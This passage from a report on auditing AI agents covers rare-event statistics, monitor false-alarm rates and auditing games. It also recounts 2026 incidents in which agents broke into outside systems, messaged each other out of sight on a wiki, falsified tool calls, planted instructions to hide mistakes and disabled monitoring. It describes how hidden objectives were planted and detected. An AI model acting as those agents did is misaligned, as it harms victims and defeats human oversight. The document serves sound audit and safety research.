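*p ≈ 3/(n × s)*

With a sensitivity of 90%, 300,000 clean sessions rule out rates above 1 in 90,000. If the detector catches only 40% of one kind of misbehaviour, the limit for that kind is 1 in 40,000. Auditors usually estimate sensitivity from planted cases, and because the estimate is uncertain, a careful auditor would use the low end of its range.

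Before looking at real use of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their automated audit found none. Supporting that claim would take 100,000 clean conversations if the audit caught every instance, or 200,000 if it caught half. They had little evidence about which detection rate was closer to the truth, because the only new behaviour they could test the audit on was fairly common.

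"Clean" here means that people checked every flag and found it false, which can be a lot of work. Suppose the month's 1,000,000 sessions include ten real cases, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the ten real cases and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. The chance that a flagged session is real, where r is the share of sessions that are real cases and f is the false-positive rate, is

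*s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))*

which comes to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. Reviewers would need 500 hours to find those nine cases.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. The same holds here, since raising the sensitivity to 100% would find one more case, while halving the false-positive rate would save 250 hours. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half of the flags to be real.

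If the reviewers can't read every flagged session, the unread ones count as missed. Suppose they read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 and find nothing. They have read only a tenth of the flagged sessions, so the effective sensitivity is 9%, and the limit is 3/(1,000,000 × 0.09), or 1 in 30,000. Reading 1,000 sessions chosen at random from the full million would have given a limit of 1 in 333. For the same amount of reading, the detector lowers the limit by a factor of 90, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate.

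### A second reviewer

The retailer could pass the flagged sessions to a second automated reviewer with the same error rates. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, the second would flag about 8 of the 9 real cases and only 100 of the 10,000 false ones. People could read the remaining 108 sessions in about five and a half hours, but the combined sensitivity would drop to 81%.

However, the two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because whatever misled the first about those 10,000 harmless sessions may also mislead the second. For example, many of the sessions might involve married couples who share an account, which looks like impersonation to both reviewers. If the second reviewer flags 30% of these sessions instead of 1%, people have to read 3,000 false alarms instead of 100.

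An auditor can't calculate the size of this overlap from the separate error rates. If each reviewer flags 1% of harmless sessions, the number that both flag could be anything from none to 10,000. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper about safety layers for AI agents, objects to multiplying the layers' reliabilities because layers that share a language model tend to fail together. It adds that joint failures are easier to bound if one layer doesn't depend on the language model, which is another reason to include fixed rules. The paper's figures are only illustrative.

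The auditor can measure the overlap by giving the second reviewer 500 of the first reviewer's flags that people have already found to be false, and counting how many it also flags. A count of 5 would suggest that the errors are independent, while a count of 150 would mean that the second stage removes only 70% of the false alarms.

### Repeated sessions from the same users

The rule of three assumes that each session is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the auditor's 1,000 sessions come from only 50 customers, with 20 each. A customer who returns about the same order, in the same style and with the same account settings, will tend to get the same treatment, so her twentieth session adds little to the first nineteen. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

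*effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here m is the number of sessions per customer, and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same customer, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out alike. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 1,000 sessions count as about 150 independent ones. The limit after a clean result rises from 1 in 333 to about 1 in 50.

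Kaur cautions that the design effect is only a rough guide when used this way, because it comes from a formula for variance. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows each customer a different rate. With the same correlation, the limit under that model is about 1 in 100, so the design effect is too pessimistic in this case, though the ordinary rule of three is still far too optimistic. The simplest remedy is to sample more customers and fewer sessions from each.

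Test results have the same problem when a developer sends each prompt several times. Kaur's example is the report on Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or about 1.2%, had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer because the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. For one of the four prompts, about half of the answers were bad.

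### Reading the riskiest sessions first

An auditor can do much better than sampling the whole log at random if she knows where the harm must occur. Suppose an impostor gains control of an account only when the agent changes its phone number or email address, and the log shows such a change in 20,000 of the month's sessions. All 100 cases are among those 20,000, a rate of 1 in 200. If she reads 1,000 of those sessions at random, her chance of seeing at least one case is over 99%, compared with 9.5% if she samples from the whole log. If she finds nothing, she can rule out more than about 60 cases a month, whereas finding nothing in 1,000 sessions from the whole log would rule out only more than about 3,000.

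Things are less favourable if the harm can also happen elsewhere, for instance because the agent sometimes reads a customer's address out to a stranger without changing anything. The auditor then has to sample both groups and weight the results by their size:

*overall rate = 2% × rate in sessions with a change + 98% × rate in the rest*

Suppose an auditor is checking a million sessions, 2% of which include a change. She reads 800 sessions with a change and finds 4 cases, then reads 200 of the others and finds none. Weighting each group by its share of all sessions, she estimates a rate of 2% × 0.5%, or 1 in 10,000. Without the weights, she would have reported 4 in 1,000, which is 40 times too high. But finding no cases in 200 sessions rules out only rates above 1.5%, so the 980,000 sessions without a change could still contain up to 14,700 cases. Concentrating on risky sessions gives a strong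 overall result only if she has a separate reason, such as a missing permission, to believe the rest are safe.

If 1 million past conversations are replayed through a new model, there is less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach here, choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for that choice afterwards, but they haven't yet tested it.

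### Making the behaviour likelier

The auditor can search the live system for inputs that trigger the behaviour, but finding one doesn't show how often customers will encounter it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such searches can find cases too unusual ever to matter, and can miss real ones by trying the wrong kind of input.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Kaur argues that its value as evidence depends on how much the search's success rate differs between unsafe and safe systems. In her invented example, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, perhaps because the judge is too quick to call an answer harmful, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The auditor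 can measure the success rate for unsafe models on a model that is known to have the behaviour. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one search, not a hundred independent trials, and the auditor has to count it that way.

Importance sampling does give a rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations to make a version that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

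*estimated rate = average of [h(x) × p(x)/q(x)]*

Here x is an answer from the altered model, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the chances that the original and altered models, respectively, would write it. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. In 500 answers, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure this rate well.

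In tests on small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. Angell and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for the next customer's wording. In one case, rewording raised the estimate for another model, Phi-4, from less than 1 in a million to 19%.

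*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. The software starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and the model's activations suggest that 2 of them are heading towards harm. The software copies those 2 until there are 50, which share their combined weight of 0.02, and cuts the other 98 down to 50, which share 0.98. The model then continues all 100. If 5 of the 50 risky answers end in harm, and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Because the software preserves the total weight of each group, the estimate is right on average even if the activations predict harm poorly, though it is then less precise.

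At still lower rates, estimates become less trustworthy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. One method that worked on activations tended to overestimate the rates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may prefer overestimates. An auditor shouldn't treat an estimate of zero from a failed search as equivalent to finding no cases in 300,000 random sessions.

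Altering activations requires white-box access, so the retailer would have to ask the model's developer to use these methods. The methods also estimate only how the model responds to given inputs, so the auditor still needs to know how often customers send those inputs.

### Forecasting from tests to use

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures among far more requests than they had tested. They gave each request a score, its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response. A request that works once in 10,000 tries will look harmless in an ordinary test, but its score is still above zero. As the number of requests grows, the highest score among them tends to rise in a regular way:

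*−ln(highest score among n requests) ≈ c × n^(−k)*

The constants c and k come from fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the retailer's auditor tests 1,000 messages from pretend impostors, and 1 message in 100 scores at least 0.01%, while 1 in 1,000 scores at least 0.1%. The −ln of these two scores is 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in messages multiplies −ln by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, a score of about 2%. She would forecast that the most effective of 100,000 messages will get a stranger into an account about one time in 50.

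To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests, forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the real figure. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real figure 72% of the time across all sizes, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

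A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction can serve as a warning, but it is too imprecise for setting a budget. To avoid the expense of asking the same question thousands of times, the researchers calculated only the chance of one particular harmful answer in the main experiments, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled repeatedly, and in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether the highest score would exceed 50%.

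Angell and colleagues later replaced the shortcut with their own estimates, which count any answer that a judge considers harmful. They took 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to forecast the highest scores among the rest. The forecasts closely matched the actual scores. They haven't tried the method on models that reason before answering, or on conversations with several turns.

### Sessions the sample doesn't represent

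Both groups tested their forecasts on requests from the same source as the requests used to fit them. Every calculation in this section depends on a similar assumption, that the audited sessions come from the same distribution as real use. If the auditor draws her 300,000 sessions from March and the retailer starts selling gift cards in April, her limit of 1 in 100,000 doesn't cover refunds on gift cards. The limit also doesn't apply if the model behaves differently when it recognises an audit.

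Kaur makes the general point that a test that finds no harm puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use, unless some assumption links the two. She compared prompts from AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.06 to the real requests. The tests therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended.

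Gaps in the log have the same effect, and the auditor can calculate how much they cost her. Suppose the retailer's log covers only 94% of sessions. The agent could in principle misbehave in all the rest, so the highest rate she can't rule out is

*6% + 94% × 3/n*

This never falls below 6%, however many clean sessions she reads. After a few thousand, she will learn more by getting access to some of the missing sessions than by reading more of the logged ones. Until then, she should report her limit for the logged sessions only, and state how many sessions the log leaves out.

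## What have audits and monitors caught and missed in practice?

In many of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, users or victims noticed the problem before the operator's own checks caught it, or the operator found it weeks later by searching old records. The table gives the dates of nine cases. The delay is the time from the start of the behaviour until somebody first noticed it, even if they didn't yet understand it.

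| Case | Where it arose | Began | First noticed | Delay | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Public product | April 24, 2025 | By April 27, through users' reactions | 3 days | April 2025 |
| Claude requests going to the wrong servers | Public product | August 5, 2025 | Late August, through users' complaints | About 3 weeks | September 2025 |
| Break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's models | Tests | April 2026 | By July 30, by Anthropic | Up to 4 months | July 30, 2026 |
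| Unapproved messages between OpenAI's agents | Training | May 12, 2026 | Late May, by an internal team | About 2 weeks | August 2026 |
| Unauthorised use of a key to look up income data | Internal OpenAI model | May 15, 2026 | May 25, by OpenAI | 10 days | September 16, 2026 |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI training or tests | June 18, 2026 | Mid-August, by OpenAI | About 8 weeks | September 23, 2026 |
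| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI tests | June 26, 2026 | September, by OpenAI | At least 9 weeks | October 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI tests | July 11, 2026 | By July 13, by Hugging Face; July 20, by OpenAI | 2 days; 9 days for OpenAI | July 16, 2026 |
| Stray instructions in an Astra model's summaries | Internal OpenAI model | July 18, 2026 | August 9, by OpenAI | About 3 weeks | September 16, 2026 |

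### Faults in public products

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and encourage bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. By April 27, users' reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day.

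The trial was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also measured whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both the ratings and the trial.

Anthropic took much longer to recognise the Claude faults of August 2025. According to its postmortem, the first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model were misrouted to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on August 25, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault worse, and it peaked on August 31 at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

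Anthropic's tests had not shown the drop in quality that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. Because the three faults had different symptoms, the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

Complaints are a poor way to detect a fault that affects few sessions. Suppose 1% of customers in the example deployment complain in a normal month, which makes 10,000 complaints. A fault that affects 0.8% of sessions and makes the customers in them ten times as likely to complain adds only 720 complaints, a rise of about 7%. The GPT-4o update changed the answers for everyone who received it, which probably explains why OpenAI needed days rather than weeks to detect the problem.

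### Agents that acted without permission

Most of the known agent incidents of 2026 arose while companies were training or testing models, not while customers were using them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes that had given agents internet access, and tasks so hard that agents tried to cheat. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers said in August that models had tried to compromise other people's systems in July, sometimes successfully. One of them, AISI, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's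 GPT-5.6 Sol.

These incidents don't show how often the same models misbehave in public products. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach without the instructions, filters and monitors it uses in its products. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when similar tests used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But the incidents had real victims, and an audit limited to public products would have missed all of them.

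#### Evidence that nobody had searched

On June 18 an OpenAI agent doing a research task got into an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics and opened files that weren't public. Australia had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* OpenAI found out about the access in mid-August, when it reviewed old training and test activity after the Hugging Face breach.

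OpenAI then took almost four weeks to tell the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's own account, reports that the notice came on September 10, 84 days after the access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, OpenAI emailed the notice to a general government address that staff checked once a day, and the responsible minister didn't hear of it until September 17. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

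Other incidents had delays similar to the Medicare one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page in mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one June case, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency that its testers hadn't given it. In its reasoning trace, the model discussed whether it had permission. In another June case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had refused its request, and repeatedly questioned in its trace whether this was ethical. The automated grader that scored the model's answers didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem.

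A model's written doubts about its own conduct are about the clearest evidence an auditor could get. OpenAI had kept the traces, so the delay seems to have happened because it didn't search them. OpenAI now monitors all its reinforcement learning and testing.

Not all the behaviours were rare. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that on July 9 OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had written instructions into summaries of its own work to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI's monitor found this in 2.15% of the summaries it checked, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. At that rate, a person who read 150 random summaries would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one case, but would have had to know that such instructions mattered.

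#### Noticed but not disclosed

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to exchange messages. Fortune (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, and that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators were deleting the pages by June. The public learned of this from independent researchers in September.

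This was partly a failure of disclosure. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and decided not to disclose it. The company answered that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since introduced rules for reporting unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security breach. Outsiders who judge a company's monitoring by its announcements can't tell whether a late announcement means the company was slow to detect the behaviour or chose to wait.

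#### A case that monitoring caught

In July, OpenAI described catching unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, in an account quoted by Zvi. The company had given some staff access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for long periods. Because this use was small-scale and monitored, OpenAI noticed the behaviour, which included attempts to get around the limits on the model's access. It paused the model, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored staff access.

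OpenAI also replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Zvi objects that OpenAI didn't explain why its earlier system had caught the behaviour only after the fact. The replay is also weak evidence about future problems, because it used situations OpenAI already knew about.

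### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company's staff saw and when. During training on May 12, an agent that should have been isolated left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents gradually turned the server into a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later security response didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

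A second warning came on July 4, when the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one of the weaknesses that agents had used, and rebuilt the server, but didn't yet understand that agents were cooperating. The rebuild erased the messages, which would have been useful evidence. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the following evening the agents had a new board.

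An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face shut it out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face could see that an autonomous system had carried out thousands of actions, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI had reasoning traces in which the agent openly discussed the attack, but no monitor was reading them.

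OpenAI says an ordinary security alert on July 19 about unusual use of login credentials finally exposed the agents. Investigators connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. But according to California's lawsuit, discussed below, OpenAI claims it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

OpenAI says its current monitor for reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how explicit the traces were. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor more sensitive to this behaviour, so the result doesn't show what the July version would have caught. An alert alone wouldn't have been enough either, since people had already seen warning signs in May. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to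 pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What investigators could learn from the transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, published their findings in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

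These records showed that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The records also showed that the agents hadn't been instructed to do any of this. Each was told to solve its task by one specified method and warned that other methods would fail.

The traces showed that many agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts test data, mainly for clues about how the test's scorer worked. These agents were stuck on impossible tasks and already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts. Without the traces, an investigator might have assumed that the agents wanted the answers. The traces also showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

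To check how complete their records were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts lacked some activity, however, so they put overall coverage of agents' activity on the board at slightly over 90%.

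About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. Every falsification the researchers found was a small, obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the order of events.

OpenAI's selection of transcripts limited what the researchers could conclude. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts covered only those that had found the board, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all agents that would attack a company.

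Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to do much of their reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation. Their analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing and ran to well over a thousand pages. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. The researchers didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

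Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would repeat the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation would need access to every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour.

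### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had looked for this kind of risk before the breach. Its Frontier Risk Report covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, as well as access to its most capable internal models and their full reasoning traces.

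METR considered what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The Hugging Face breach four months later was consistent with that assessment. Agents did act together without anyone's knowledge, and they had access to Hugging Face only until the company shut them out. But METR had made a general forecast about capability, which OpenAI couldn't have used to identify a particular server to inspect in May.

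METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also compiles the known cases of agents misbehaving. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Participating companies shared only 2 more, anonymously. METR added cases from its own evaluations and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they didn't report or catch.

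The terms of the project also favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, until it approved the release of its private information. They could remove private details but not veto the report. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions.

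### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI's own account of May, if accurate, supports at least the claim that it missed such signs, but does not settle whether it broke the law.

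California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

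OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state's claims are still allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on November 22.

IBTimes UK points out that the complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A month before the suit, OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents. The two figures may not count the same things, but if they do, the page listed fewer than a quarter of the cases. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about.

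### Incidents that nobody noticed

These figures exclude incidents that nobody noticed. OpenAI warned that its September reports didn't measure how often its models misbehave. The large number of cases from May and June may mean agents behaved worse in those months, or only that OpenAI searched those records more thoroughly. In September the company expected its review to take several more months, so the number of cases may rise without any new misbehaviour.

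The table probably understates delays for a similar reason. It was compiled in 2026, so it can include recent incidents only if they were discovered quickly. An incident from June 2026 that someone discovers in 2027, for example, will have a delay of at least six months but can't appear in the table.

An auditor can sometimes estimate the number of unnoticed cases by comparing two separate searches, a method that biologists use to count animals:

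*estimated total = (cases found by the first search × cases found by the second) / cases found by both*

Suppose the retailer's log review finds 40 accounts that the agent gave to impostors, and customers report 20, including 10 that the review also found. The review found half of the cases that customers reported, so if it found half of all cases, the total is 80. The two searches together found 50, so nobody noticed about 30.

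This works only if the searches are independent and every case has a similar chance of being found. Real incidents rarely meet those conditions. If an agent floods a website with requests, both the site's owner and the agent's operator are likely to notice, so the two lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Cases where an agent quietly reads a file may appear on neither list, and the overlap between the lists gives no information about them.

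## How well do auditors find behaviour hidden on purpose?

Real incidents can't show what share of hidden behaviour audits find, because nobody knows how many cases were missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team (usually called the red team) plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another (the blue team) tries to find it. The red team knows what it planted, so it can check the blue team's report.

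The retailer in the example deployment could run a small auditing game of its own. A manager makes four copies of the customer-service agent and changes the instructions of two so that they skip the identity check when a customer mentions a bereavement. The auditor gets all four copies and a week to investigate. The two unaltered copies matter as much as the altered ones, because without them an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every copy.

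Planted transcripts test whether a search can find misbehaviour that is already in the log. An auditing game tests more, because the auditor usually has to make the behaviour appear first, or find signs of it inside the model.

### A hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four blue teams audited one model. The hidden objective concerned reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgment to score a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 faults that reward models might have, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these faults as real, then trained the model to exploit 47 of them.

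The model exploited the remaining five as well. This suggests it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, rather than just learning 47 separate habits. The red team also trained it not to admit this.

After an open-ended investigation, each blue team learned about one of the model's odd behaviours. The team then had to explain the cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model through an API but couldn't see its training data, failed.

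Access to the training data made the biggest difference. All three successful teams found the small group of documents that had taught the model about the faults. They could then get the full list of faults by reading those documents or by asking the model about the subject.

Auditors got clues by questioning the model, which rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. When those words looked like the start of private notes, the model's output sometimes showed that it was avoiding mentioning reward models. Anthropic found that the model concealed less when it had to write the user's messages as well as its own.

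#### What the sparse autoencoder added

Some teams also looked inside the model. A model's activations are long lists of numbers, and each number plays a part in many different concepts, so an auditor can't read them directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

*activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ*

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at that moment. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once and each is more likely to have a recognisable meaning. The auditor works out that meaning by reading the texts in which the feature is most active.

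A researcher on the fastest team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that the sentence activated until they found one that responded to text about reward-model faults.

Anthropic later found that the sparse autoencoder hadn't been necessary for this. An ordinary search of the training data for documents similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well. But the search didn't help explain why the model had put chocolate in an omelette, because searching with the recipe returned only other recipes. The sparse autoencoder showed that features about reward-model faults were active while the model wrote the recipe, and the researchers confirmed the link by switching those features on and off.

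Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Only one team lacked the training data, so its failure could have had other causes. Every team knew that something was wrong with the model, and there was no harmless model that they could have flagged by mistake. A real fault also may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

#### The open replication

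Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with published weights. Questioning this version revealed even less. In the original study, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the faults when the model wrote the user's messages, and 11.4% did when it completed a text about "the assistant". Both rates were close to zero in the replication.

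The researchers then applied an existing sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on this model or its documents. One of the 20 most active features fired when the model exploited a fault, whether by recommending a film or by writing a needless decimal. It also fired on the documents describing the faults.

This is encouraging, but Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what to look for. In the unaltered Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run a game with human teams and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

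### AuditBench

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using a language model as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

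The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for each pairing of model and tool, or 896 per tool.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
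| Text completion, in which the model continues plain text outside a chat, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

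The helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them all and returned the answers together. The helper was the main source of the improvement, since without it the same three methods were no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had text completion but no helper, it never used text completion.

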